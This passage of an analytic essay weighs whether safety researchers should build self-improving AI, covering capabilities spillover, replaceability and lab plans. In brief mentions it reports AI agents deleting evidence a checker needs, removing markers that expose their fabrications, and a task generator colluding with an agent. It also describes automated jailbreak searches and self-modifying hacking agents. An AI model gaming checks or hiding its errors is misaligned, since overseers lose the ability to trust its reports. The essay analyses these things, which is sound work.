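Researchers continue to develop searches like Rainbow Teaming. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) evolves attack strategies instead of prompt wording, and labels each cell of the grid so defenders can sort the results. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the fixed grid with groups that form from similar prompts. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment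 Generation* (2026) extends the approach to models that control robots. Still, there is little public evidence that these searches have become standard practice.

### Do these tools justify building self-improving AI?

All of these programs are bounded searches, so their success is at most a weak reason for safety researchers to build general self-improving AI.

One reply is that the tools grew out of more general research. *AgentBreeder*, for example, builds on an earlier system that Hu, Lu and Clune made to find more capable agents. That is true, but the reply fits badly with Clune's belief that self-improving AI is inevitable. If other people will do the general research anyway, safety researchers can adapt the results, as Rosser and Foerster did at Oxford. Safety researchers would need to do the general research themselves only if others didn't do it or kept it secret. Companies might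 well keep it secret now that they are competing to build self-improving AI.

Another reply is that testers will have to improve as fast as the models they test. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue similarly that more capable systems would also be better at finding the situations in which an agent fails. But a tester can improve without rewriting itself. For the Gandalf experiments, Dharna, Lu and Clune used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o because they needed a model better at coding. An evaluator with access to a lab's newest model could do the same.

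The best evidence that self-modification itself helps comes from cybersecurity. *CyberEvolver* (2026) describes an agent that revises its own scaffold after failing to break into a target. It did better than the original agent with 16 attempts at each target, which suggests that revising the scaffold helped more than trying again. A defender could use such an agent to find flaws that a fixed one would miss. But its purpose is narrow, and a program can check whether a break-in succeeded. Its success is a reason to build self-modifying security testers, which is a much smaller project than building an AI that improves itself at everything.

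### Do attackers benefit as much as defenders?

*CyberEvolver* calls self-improving hacking scaffolds "inherently dual-use", and the same is true of a search for harmful prompts. An attacker could run the search privately on a downloaded model and use the results against a commercial one. Prompts that Rainbow Teaming found against one model worked on other models about half as often, and those it found against Llama 3 worked on GPT-4o 66% of the time.

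*AgentBreeder* is weaker evidence for this worry than it first appears. Rosser and Foerster also ran the search with a reward for unsafe answers, and concluded that unsafe designs were easier to find than safe ones. But after ten rounds, the most unsafe design gave harmful answers 81.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the worst starting design, a difference within the margin of error. Their search for safer designs made far larger changes, though it ran for twice as many rounds.

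Defenders can change the model, which gives them one clear advantage over attackers. A developer can search for weaknesses before release, retrain the model on what the search finds, and repeat. Attackers also had automated methods such as PAIR before Rainbow Teaming existed, so keeping Rainbow Teaming secret would not have stopped them from automating their attacks. But defenders keep their advantage only if they can update the model people use. A company that runs its model on its own servers can replace it whenever a search finds a new weakness. If the company has released the model for download, it can't fix the copies people already have, and attackers can keep searching them indefinitely.

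## How much does this work speed up what it studies?

Like an attacker, a company that wants a stronger self-improving system can read a safety researcher's papers and run the same code. Critics therefore object that safety researchers who build open-ended systems may bring dangerous ones closer, and so do more harm than good. Capabilities spillover, the speed-up in AI ability caused by safety work, is hard to measure, but a few published experiments give some idea of its size.

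### How safety work speeds up AI

Spillover can happen in several ways. Another group can rebuild a method from its published description, or use the code if it has been released. Even people who know only that a method works have a better idea of where to spend their money. Researchers who learn to build these systems also take the skill with them when they change jobs.

A safety fix can also cause spillover by making a system good enough to use. The overlap that Hughes and colleagues noted between safety problems and practical ones therefore supports the objection. If a safety researcher learns to steer a search away from dangerous results and shares the method, a company can probably use it to steer a search away from useless results, and then has a reason to pay for a larger search.

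Safety researchers have already argued over a similar case, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Paul Christiano helped develop the method at OpenAI as a step towards alignment, and it later helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT. He defended the work in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, arguing that researchers need basic solutions in place before they can make progress on harder alignment problems. He also thought the method had mattered little to companies' income by then, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. Avoiding the method, he argued, would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and made progress more abrupt once they noticed. Critics replied that ChatGPT's success had drawn money and competitors into the field.

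Researchers can test part of this dispute by training the same model once with human feedback and once with imitation, then comparing the results. They can't test how much investors would have spent if ChatGPT hadn't been released in 2022. Experiments on open-ended systems can likewise show what a method adds to a system, but not how much excitement it causes.

### From Berkeley mazes to DeepMind

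Unsupervised environment design is a useful test case because people with a strong interest in safety helped invent it, and a frontier lab later used it. The developer leaves some features of a training environment open, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and an algorithm chooses them to suit the agent's progress. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) introduced the idea at Berkeley in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. Their co-authors included Stuart Russell, a leading advocate of AI safety, and Andrew Critch, who works on existential risk from AI, and a gift from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative helped pay for the work. Their algorithm, PAIRED, looks for environments with high regret, meaning a large gap between the agent's reward and the best possible one. PAIRED's task generator later colluded with one of its two agents.

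The paper's main aim was to train more capable agents with less work for developers. Safety was a secondary motive, which appears in a closing statement on broader impact. Dennis and colleagues write there that many risks come from AI acting unexpectedly in situations its designer hadn't considered, and that generated environments might reveal such cases before deployment. They also warn of job losses and better automated weapons, so they had thought about misuse before they released their code.

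A theorem in the paper shows why the two aims are hard to separate. Suppose every outcome is either a success or a failure, the gap in reward between the two is larger than the differences among successes or among failures, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. Minimizing the worst-case regret will then produce a policy that also succeeds wherever possible, which a safety researcher would call reliable and a company would call capable. In a labyrinth that no agent had trained on, PAIRED's agents reached the goal in 40% of trials. Agents trained against an adversary that only tried to make them fail reached it in 10%, and agents trained in random mazes never did. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), a thesis on these methods, describes their purpose as producing generally capable agents and connects them with artificial general intelligence.

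DeepMind used a later version of the method to train AdA, the agent with 25 billion task variants. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) reports that AdA could learn unfamiliar tasks in a simulated 3D world about as quickly as people. Its training program kept an archive of the tasks on which AdA's estimated regret was highest. At each step, it either trained AdA on a task from the archive or tried a new one at random. If the new task had a higher estimated regret than the lowest in the archive, it replaced that lowest task.

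DeepMind compared this program with two alternatives, which gives a rough idea of how much the regret method added. The regret method did far better than the first alternative, which picked tasks at random. The second extended an earlier DeepMind method and kept a task only if AdA's scores on it differed suitably from those of an agent that did nothing. This also did far better than random selection. The regret method beat it by a smaller margin, and its advantage was greatest when agents had many attempts at each task.

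The smaller difference is the better estimate of spillover, because DeepMind would presumably have used its own method if the Berkeley idea hadn't existed. AdA also needed a large attention-based memory to adapt to the tasks. The regret method therefore helped one agent, but only to a limited extent. AdA was not a language model, so we can infer little from the comparison about whether the method sped up the systems that worry people most today.

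Michael Dennis moved to DeepMind, where he became one of the main contributors to Genie, a model that turns a picture into a playable world. In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) trained it on 30,000 hours of video from platform games. One part of the model learned to sort the changes between frames into eight actions. Another learned to predict the next frame from the previous frames and an action, so a person could play by choosing actions. Dennis worked on the prediction model, scaling and measuring the results, while Clune advised.

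Dennis worked on Genie, which shares his earlier work's aim of creating an unlimited supply of places to train agents, but its main experiments don't use regret to design environments. In 2024 he, Hughes and their co-authors suggested that models like Genie, combined with learned rewards, could generate an open-ended series of tasks. The original Genie produced about one frame per second and could remember only 16 frames. *From Masks to Worlds* (2025) reports that Genie 3 produced 24 frames per second and minutes of coherent play, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) puts its visual memory at about a minute. It would be wrong to credit this progress to the 2020 paper. An objector can fairly say that a safety-minded project helped train someone who then worked on Genie, but nobody can say how much later Genie would have arrived without him.

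The same research has also helped safety. In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used regret to stop agents from learning the wrong goal. But they worked with small maze games, while DeepMind had trained AdA for up to 100 billion steps two years earlier. So far, the method has been used on a larger scale to build capable agents than to make agents safer.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's descendants

Other researchers took up the Darwin Gödel Machine, Clune and colleagues' archive of self-editing coding agents, much more quickly. The Huxley-Gödel Machine appeared later in 2025, from a group that included Jürgen Schmidhuber. It kept the self-editing agents but chose which ones to build on by how well their descendants performed. *Hyperagents* followed in March 2026, led by Jenny Zhang, who had also led the work on the original machine. She and two co-authors worked on *Hyperagents* as interns at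 Meta, so both the method and its lead researcher reached a large AI company.

*Hyperagents* kept the archive and a similar rule for choosing parents. It removed one restriction. In the original machine, a fixed procedure that people had written for coding tasks told each agent what to improve. A hyperagent can rewrite that procedure. Zhang and colleagues tested the change on two tasks outside coding: predicting whether a conference would accept a paper, and writing rewards that train a simulated robot. These are the median scores from five runs, on tests held back from training:

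| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Original machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Original machine, adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents without the archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |

*Hyperagents* made little progress without the inherited archive, so the earlier work contributed something essential. But the scores of zero make that contribution look larger than it was. In paper review, the starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, and part of the later gain came from learning to do so.

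The gain over the original machine also shrank once people had adapted the original to the new tasks, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. On the Polyglot coding benchmark, the system in *Hyperagents* rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the original's. The new system mainly saved people the work of adapting it to each task. That saving is still a form of spillover, and it may matter more in the long run than a higher score.

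The skill of improving agents also carried over to a new subject. Zhang and colleagues took improvers that had developed on the paper and robot tasks and had them build agents for grading mathematics. In 50 rounds, they raised the score from zero to 0.630, while the original improver didn't raise it at all. But this head start mostly disappeared when both kinds of system kept improving themselves for 200 rounds. The experienced ones reached 0.640 and the new ones 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance.

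By September, about six months later, researchers in China and Singapore had applied the approach to an unrelated field, algorithms that learn how to solve optimization problems. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* borrows its way of choosing parents from both earlier systems and likewise has an agent that edits its own instructions. The researchers used a DeepSeek model and report that the resulting algorithms beat ones designed by people. They released their code, as Zhang and colleagues had.

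All this is good evidence that the ideas spread, but weaker evidence that they sped up frontier AI. *Hyperagents* rewrote the code around its language model, not the model itself. Labs may have used the published methods to train new models, but they rarely disclose enough about their training for outsiders to tell.

### Separating safety from ability

Researchers could reduce spillover by choosing safety problems whose solutions don't make AI more capable in general. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika promoted this idea and called the unwanted side effects "capabilities externalities". Both later worked with Ren, Basart and colleagues on *Safetywashing* (2024), which looked for a way to tell which problems qualify. The title is their word for presenting capability gains as safety progress.

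They tested 26 chat models on standard benchmarks of ability, such as mathematics and general knowledge, and put the scores on a common scale. They then found the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it served as its capability score. Finally, they calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark followed their ranking by capability. A higher safety score always means a safer model, so a negative figure means that more capable models tend to be less safe:

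| Safety benchmark | What a model must do | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answer questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognize everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Calibration error | Be as confident as its accuracy justifies | 20.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resist prompts designed to get around its safeguards | −31.4% |
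| Sycophancy | Not simply repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks mostly measured general ability. Small differences in a measure can be decisive, as two measures of calibration show. The Brier score, a common measure of how good a model's probabilities are, splits into two parts. If a model is right with probability p when it states confidence c, the score is

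$$\mathbb{E}[(p-c)^2]+\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$$

and lower is better. The first part measures whether the model's confidence is justified. The second shrinks as the model becomes more accurate, even if its confidence is no better justified. After reversing the Brier score so that higher meant better, Ren, Basart and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. For calibration error, which leaves the second part out, the correlation was only 20.1%.

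"Safetywashing" didn't test open-ended methods, but its results suggest where safety work is likely to spill over into general ability. Resistance to jailbreaks, which Rainbow Teaming tries to improve, doesn't come automatically with greater ability, so spillover seems less likely there. It seems more likely for PAIRED, which tries to improve success in unfamiliar mazes, because that is close to what people mean by general ability. The paper also includes a warning that people tend to count work by famous safety researchers as safety research by default. Russell's and Critch's names could have this effect on unsupervised environment design, although the PAIRED paper was open about its main aim.

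However, the method only shows how safety scores tend to change across models as capability rises. It can't measure spillover, which is the effect of safety work on capability. A technique could improve a safety score that doesn't correlate with capability and still make the model more capable. To find out, researchers have to apply the technique to a model and measure both its safety and its capability. Samvelyan and colleagues did this with Rainbow Teaming, and their retrained model was safer but no more capable. The direct spillover was therefore about zero, although a safer model may also be easier to sell.

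### Could safety work make the eventual disaster worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, make a more radical argument, in which safety work can do harm without adding to anyone's technical knowledge. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only help her fall from higher, so it would be wrong to give it to her. The argument about AI has four premises:

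1. AI will at some point suffer a serious safety failure.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. With safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do things that they expect to make matters worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present an argument that people shouldn't provide safety measures. They offer it as a puzzle, since the conclusion looks highly implausible, and ask readers which premise they would give up. They doubt that safety can improve fast enough to avoid failure altogether, because safeguards depend on fallible people and near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than destruction. Even if the two were evenly matched, bad luck would sometimes lead to destruction.

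The case for building relies on learning from early failures. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if safety measures make one climb end worse, the same reasoning applies to every later climb. But they count something as a failure only if it directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. The failures that builders hope to learn from are far smaller, such as the agent that removed the markers used to detect its fabrications. People can learn from thousands of these before the first failure that Cappelen and colleagues would count.

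The argument also depends heavily on disaster being certain. Suppose a safety measure doubles the harm a disaster would do but cuts its probability from 50% to 10%. The expected harm then falls by 60%. But if disaster is certain whatever anyone does, the measure only doubles the harm. People who think safety work can substantially lower the probability therefore have good reason to reject the conclusion.

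Even so, what the third premise describes could happen. Cappelen and colleagues point out that AI that seems safe may attract more funding, and so become dangerous sooner. This applies just as much to researchers who only test and repair other people's systems, so it isn't a reason to avoid building in particular. But builders can also supply the methods that make the next system more powerful.

### Is the contribution too small to matter?

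Builders can reply that safety researchers are a small part of a very large effort. The survey of self-improving agents by Zhe Ren and colleagues supports this. It traces programs that learn to improve their own learning back to Schmidhuber's work in 1987, and describes dozens of current methods from many groups. It also explains that the older ideas were hard to scale because programs had to search through huge numbers of low-level changes to code or network weights. Language models removed much of that difficulty by suggesting sensible changes. If so, the companies that trained those models did more for self-improving AI than any one search method.

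That makes a large speed-up from a typical project unlikely, but a researcher with too little influence to speed up AI much may also have too little to make it much safer. Whether the project is worthwhile depends on which effect is larger. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra year of preparation would lower the chance of a catastrophe by two percentage points. Research that brought dangerous systems forward by a month would then have to lower the chance by about 0.17 points in some other way to break even. If it brought them forward by a day, it would need to lower the chance by only about 0.005 points.

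Averages can also mislead, because a few ideas matter far more than the rest. Dennis and colleagues couldn't have known in 2020 that DeepMind would use a version of their method three years later. So a small budget doesn't show that a safety researcher's project will have little effect.

Another reply is that failures in weak systems do little harm, so it is better to have them now. The Darwin Gödel Machine's failures harmed nobody, and its builders learned from them. But this justifies building a stronger system only if researchers can't learn the same thing from a weaker one. Ofria's organisms had no language model and couldn't edit the rules of the search, and he still learned from them that organisms could evade his test.

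### Could builders keep their work private?

A safety researcher can try to prevent spillover by not publishing, though partial secrecy has a poor record. DeepMind withheld Genie's trained model and data but described a smaller version that anyone could train on a single chip. Within the year, *Learning Generative Interactive Environments By Trained Agent Exploration* (2024) presented a reworked version of Genie and cited another group's open-source copy. Both were much smaller than DeepMind's model, so secrecy did keep the most expensive part from outsiders, but it didn't stop them from using the idea.

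Complete secrecy would work better, but it would remove much of the reason for doing the work, because other builders can't avoid a failure they have never heard of. Zhang and colleagues released the logs of *Hyperagents*, including every change to the code, so that others could audit them, but the logs are also a detailed record of which changes worked. Anthropic faced the same problem with METR's study of its research, and redacted evidence that could have helped competitors.

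One compromise is to publish how an agent failed without releasing the code that produced it. The finding that an agent will delete the evidence a checker needs, even when its instructions forbid this, is useful without that code. Researchers could share the code and logs only with evaluators who agree not to pass them on. That would prevent the easiest forms of spillover while keeping most of the benefit to safety, though the people who built the agent would still take what they know to their next job.

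### What would measure the effect

Citations show that people have read a paper, but not that it saved them time. AdA's comparison of training methods is a better example to follow. A frontier lab could retrain a system without a borrowed method, using the best alternative it already had, and report how much more computing power it needed to reach the same score. Dividing that extra computing power by the rate at which the lab's computing power was growing would give a rough estimate of the delay. Smaller experiments could test a system before and after a safety fix to measure whether the fix makes it more useful as well as safer.

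Labs could also record which outside papers their engineers used and when they were already working on something similar. This would help distinguish ideas a lab adopted from ideas it was about to have itself. Evaluators with employee-like access could check the records without making the details public. Until someone collects this evidence, safety researchers can judge the risk only project by project. It is lowest for a narrow tool that finds failures without improving the model's general abilities, and highest for a published method that lets a system improve itself at any task.

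## If one researcher declines, does someone else do the work?

A safety researcher who joins a company speeds up AI only if the company would have gone more slowly without them. Someone with an offer from a company working on self-improving AI may therefore argue that declining would achieve nothing, because the company would hire another person who would speed up AI just as much and care less about safety. This depends on replaceability, which is how far someone else would do the same work if one person declined it. Clune's claim that self-improving AI is inevitable is about the whole field, so it doesn't show what would happen to one job if a researcher turned it down.

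80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that helps people find careers that do good, applied this argument to investment banking in an early article, *The replaceability effect*. Suppose banking does harm. Plenty of people want the job, so if an ethical applicant declines, someone else will take it, and that person will probably give little to charity. An applicant who plans to give away half their salary may therefore do more good by taking the job. 80,000 Hours added that the job would still do some harm, so nobody should take it without a plan to use it for good.

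Replaceability reduces the good that people do as well as the harm. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2014) imagined a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If the charity would otherwise have hired someone who saved nine, she adds only one. A safety researcher who discounts the harm of a job because someone else would do it has to discount its benefits in the same way.

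### A small model

Suppose that the company would fill the post anyway with probability r. The researcher would do safety work worth s₁ and speed up AI by a₁. The replacement would do safety work worth s₂ and speed up AI by a₂. Joining then adds s₁ − r·s₂ of safety and a₁ − r·a₂ of acceleration. If each unit of acceleration does c units of harm, the net value of joining is

$$V=(s_1-r\,s_2)-c\,(a_1-r\,a_2)$$

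Take some invented numbers. The researcher does 3 units of safety work and the replacement does 1. Both speed up AI by 10 units, and each of those units costs 0.5. The net value is then 4r − 2, so joining is worthwhile only if the company is more likely than not to fill the post anyway. The table also shows what happens if the replacement would do just as much safety work, and if the researcher is 40% better than the replacement at speeding up AI:

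| Chance that the company fills the post anyway | Original numbers | Replacement equally good at safety (s₂ = 3) | Researcher better at speeding up AI (a₁ = 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.6 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| 50% | 0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| 20% | −1.2 | −1.6 | −3.2 |

With either change, joining does no good at any value of r. The case for joining therefore depends on how the researcher differs from the replacement, and if they differ in the wrong way, a high chance of replacement doesn't justify joining.

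Rearranging the formula shows who needs the argument:

$$V=(s_1-c\,a_1)-r\,(s_2-c\,a_2)$$

The part before r is the value of the researcher's own work, which is −2 in the original example, while the replacement's work is worth −4. The researcher does harm, and joining helps only because it may keep out someone who would do more. If the researcher did 6 units of safety work instead of 3, their own work would be worth 1, and joining would do good whether or not anyone else wanted the job. So only people who think their own work would do more harm than good on its own need the replaceability argument to justify joining. Clune, who expects self-improving AI to do more good than harm, needs it less than someone who thinks nobody should be building it yet.

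A positive value isn't enough to justify joining, either. If the researcher could do 2 units of good elsewhere, a job worth 1.6 is the wrong choice.

### Would the company find someone else?

80,000 Hours later apologized for making replaceability sound too simple. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it admitted that it had sometimes suggested a person's direct impact is typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defense of harmful jobs. It worried that the same idea had discouraged people from joining organizations that do a lot of good. It still held that people make less difference than they appear to, but nobody knows how much less. Even if the difference is only half as large as it appears, a person who takes a very harmful job can still do a lot of harm.

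One reason for the change was that an employer may not find anyone else suitable at the same salary. This matters for AI companies, where the number of applicants can make each one look easy to replace. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, updated August 2024) points out that high salaries and fast hiring suggest a shortage of talent. If talent is short, one more capable person means more work done. Some employers don't have a fixed number of posts. Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* says that the trading firm Jane Street hires every qualified person it can find, so a new employee takes nobody's place. At an AI company that hired this way, r would be close to zero however many people applied.

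The answer also depends on the task. Many people can adapt a published method such as *Hyperagents*, but far fewer could have invented it, and language models are taking over much of the coding. A company may therefore lose very little time when a programmer declines a job, but it loses more when the person who declines would have decided what to try next.

Even if a company is sure to fill a post, the person it would otherwise have hired may do the same work elsewhere. Suppose that in the original example the company has a 90% chance of filling the post, but half of the candidates it turns away do the same work for a competitor. Joining then prevents the replacement's work only 45% of the time, and the value of joining falls from 1.6 to −0.2. The displaced candidate might in turn displace someone at the competitor, and so on. The effect of joining depends on whether it raises the total number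 of people building these systems. If every capable candidate finds such work somewhere, a researcher who joins adds one to that total, even if someone else would have filled the original post.

A job offer is also evidence that the company thinks the researcher would do the work better than the next candidate. 80,000 Hours argues that, although hiring is imperfect, an offer gives the researcher reason to believe this too, and that being better at harmful work is bad. This is a problem for Clune's wish to attract the best people to self-improving AI, because the best builders are the people whose absence would slow the work most. They speed it up by joining even if they care about safety, so they have to do enough extra safety work to outweigh that.

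Founders have an especially weak claim that someone else would have done the same, because they create jobs instead of filling existing ones. If Clune and his co-founders hadn't started Recursive, investors might have funded another company with the same aim, so r is not zero. But that company would have needed founders whom investors trusted as much, and it might have started later or chosen a different method. A founder also accelerates AI development through employees who would otherwise have done something harmless. However, a founder can decide what a company tests and when it stops, which few employees can, so founding a company raises the possible value of safety work as well as the possible harm.

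### Is it wrong even if someone else would do it?

Some philosophers reject the argument even when joining is expected to lead to a better outcome. The best-known example is in Bernard Williams's half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He has poor health and small children, and his wife's job, which supports the family, is straining them all. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older man replies that if George refuses, the post will certainly go to someone with no scruples, who will probably pursue the research with greater zeal. He is offering George the job partly because the other candidate's zeal alarms him.

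In the model, r is 1 and George would speed up the research less than his replacement, so George should accept. Williams agrees that utilitarians, who judge acts by how much they add to total well-being, would reach this answer and think it obvious, but he considers it wrong. He argues that people are specially responsible for what they do themselves, rather than for what others do. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments he has built his life around. Williams thinks it is an attack on George's integrity to expect him to set that commitment aside because another man's plans have changed the calculation.

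Williams's objection applies to a safety researcher who has campaigned for a halt to self-improving AI and then joins the work because a less careful person would otherwise get the job. It doesn't apply to Clune, who has no commitment against such AI and so doesn't violate his integrity by building it. The philosopher Mark Budolfson proposes that moral reasons against taking part in a harmful practice depend on how essential the harm is to the act. A chemical weapon is meant to harm people, while a company developing self-improving AI doesn't intend a catastrophe. On his view, the AI job is easier to defend than George's, though a catastrophe would be just as bad.

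MacAskill accepts for the sake of argument that George should refuse, but he thinks integrity can also be a reason to take an objectionable job. Friedrich Engels hated capitalism and his job at a capitalist firm, but he worked there to pay for Karl Marx's research. MacAskill regards this as a sign of integrity, because Engels was willing to do what his deepest commitment required. Engels's case is only a partial guide for safety researchers, because his job paid for the cause he believed in, whereas a researcher who builds self-improving AI has to do good through the dangerous work itself.

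Jonathan Glover defended a view much closer to the model in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He held that if an act truly makes no difference to the overall outcome, people should accept that conclusion and not look for absolute prohibitions. Against Williams, he argued that people can examine their moral feelings and discard any that conflict with the rest, without losing their integrity. He also thought that refusing to be the one who does harm puts too much weight on the difference between doing harm and knowingly letting it happen. People often admire someone who refuses on principle, but that doesn't prove that refusing was right.

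Glover nevertheless criticized the excuse that someone else will do it, because he thought an act that seems to make no difference often makes some. He imagined 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each take one villager's lunch. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 bowls. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but all of them go hungry again. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, which is a whole lunch.

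The same reasoning applies to a defense of AI work that an anonymous adviser gave to 80,000 Hours. In 2021, around 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, so one more person would add only about 1/6,000 to the field. The adviser thought a safety-minded person could learn enough to outweigh that contribution. That may be right, but a 1/6,000 share of a very large harm isn't negligible.

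Glover pointed to other effects of taking or refusing a weapons job. A scientist who declines can do useful research elsewhere, while the rival who takes the post probably wouldn't have chosen other work for its social value. Refusing can also make weapons work slightly less respectable, and it leaves the scientist free to oppose it without looking like a hypocrite. A scientist who accepts, intending to work as slowly as possible without getting fired, has to deceive colleagues constantly, and the habit may spread. Deliberate inefficiency can be admirable, as in MacAskill's example of Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis less efficiently than a replacement would have and used the profits to save about 1,200 Jews. But a safety researcher who secretly slowed a company down would probably lose the trust needed to make its systems safer.

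One refusal can also encourage others, a kind of effect Glover called a spiral. Each respected safety researcher who joins a company may likewise make the next more willing to join. Glover accepted that most people have little such influence, because few are as famous as Bertrand Russell.

A group can have a much lower r than any one of its members, because a company that could easily replace one researcher might be unable to replace fifty. With the original numbers, if r is 0.9 for each researcher and 0.2 for all fifty together, each can calculate that joining is worth 1.6 when the others join. Yet the result is worse if all fifty join than if all fifty refuse. Glover doubted that asking "What if everyone did that?" helps someone who must act alone, since refusing doesn't make anyone else refuse. But researchers who can agree on a policy should use the group's r.

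If researchers agreed to refuse the work, one who joined anyway would be treating the others unfairly, even if the company could easily have found someone else. Glover gave little weight to this kind of unfairness when it places no burden on others. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on his paper, replies that people who care about fairness think it matters even when no one is worse off.

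### Can a replaceable researcher have influence?

If others would readily do all of a researcher's work, that researcher's joining changes neither how fast AI advances nor how safe it is. The case for joining is therefore strongest when others would readily do the researcher's share of the building but not the safety work.

A researcher who is hard to replace must do more safety work for joining to do good. With the original numbers, the researcher must do more than 1.4 units if the company has a 90% chance of filling the post anyway, and more than 4.2 units, three times as much, if the chance is 20%.

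Whether both conditions can hold depends partly on where the influence comes from. Some employees have influence because they are hard to replace, so the company takes a threat to resign seriously. They can't also claim that the work would have gone ahead just as fast without them. Others have influence because they do useful work that nobody else there would have done. They can be replaceable as builders, but they need enough authority to get their safety measures adopted.

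Seniority doesn't guarantee that authority. In spring 2024, several senior members of OpenAI's "superalignment" team left, citing a lack of support. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power but reportedly hadn't provided it. OpenAI then dissolved the team. Arden Koehler and 80,000 Hours (2024) wrote, in a post introducing 80,000 Hours' revised advice, that events of the past year had made them more concerned about working at frontier companies. 80,000 Hours now favors jobs aimed directly at reducing risk, such as alignment research and information security. It recommends avoiding most others, including research to make models more powerful, unless the applicant strongly trusts the company's leaders. It also says that hoping to change a company's culture shouldn't be a major reason for joining.

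Opponents of joining the leading labs face a similar tension. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues both that one more researcher is unlikely to improve the odds of a good outcome much and that working at the leading labs is irresponsible. Both claims can be true, even though someone too unimportant to help might also seem too unimportant to do harm. The labs put most of their resources into making AI more powerful, so an employee's work may add to that effort even if the company ignores their advice on safety.

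The case for joining assumes that a safety researcher would barely speed up a company's work but would make it safer. These are most likely to both be true when something other than the researcher sets the company's pace. Suppose a company has a fixed amount of computing power for its experiments, and any competent engineer would use it about equally well. Hiring a safety researcher would then hardly change how quickly the company's agents improve, but could change what they are able to tamper with. For instance, an engineer who moved The AI Scientist's time limit out of the program's reach would have made that system safer without needing to be better than a replacement at automating research. This counts in favor of joining only if the replacement would have left the limit where it was and, if not hired, would not speed up a competitor instead.

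Before deciding, applicants can find out some of what would happen if they declined. 80,000 Hours suggests asking an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them. A safety researcher could also ask which safety tasks would go undone and who at the company could overrule their decisions.

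## Will frontier labs build open-ended systems whatever safety researchers do?

Clune believes humanity is certain to build self-improving AI. If he is right, an applicant's decision matters less. Companies now seem almost certain to try, but people's decisions may still stop them or greatly change the result, because the heads of leading labs have begun to choose how fast they go.

### The companies that are trying

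Clune's company, Recursive, is the most explicit about open-ended self-improvement. According to The Decoder, it raised $650 million at a $4.65 billion valuation in May 2026 and plans to automate AI research first and other sciences afterward. The Next Web (2026) reported that its founders include former leaders from Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Recursive later signed a $410 million deal to run its research system on Amazon's cloud. In Amazon's press release, Recursive's chief executive, Richard Socher, predicts that the system's advantage over human researchers "will compound" as it runs on its own.

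Recursive published its first results in June. Its system proposes an idea, writes the code, runs an experiment, checks the result and chooses what to try next. *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports record results on three benchmarks: training a language model on a fixed budget, training a small model quickly, and speeding up the low-level programs that run on AI chips. The system pursued a target objective in each case, so these searches were bounded, though the company's later ones may not be.

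Sakana AI, which helped develop The AI Scientist and the Darwin Gödel Machine, set up a laboratory for recursive self-improvement in June. Its *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* describes a future stage in which agents write, test and verify the code of the models they run on. In August, Jeff Dean, Quoc Le and two other prominent researchers left Google to start Discovery Loop, which is also pursuing AI that improves how AI is developed.

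None of these start-ups is a frontier lab. The frontier labs are more cautious about the goal, but they are moving towards it. Contrary to Clune, Anthropic writes that recursive self-improvement is "not inevitable", but it thinks current trends point that way. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Sam Altman expects OpenAI to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), OpenAI has also warned that self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers don't share information about it. Google appears to be less far along. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that Gemini 4 Argon has not reached Google's warning thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research,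 according to Google's documentation for the model.

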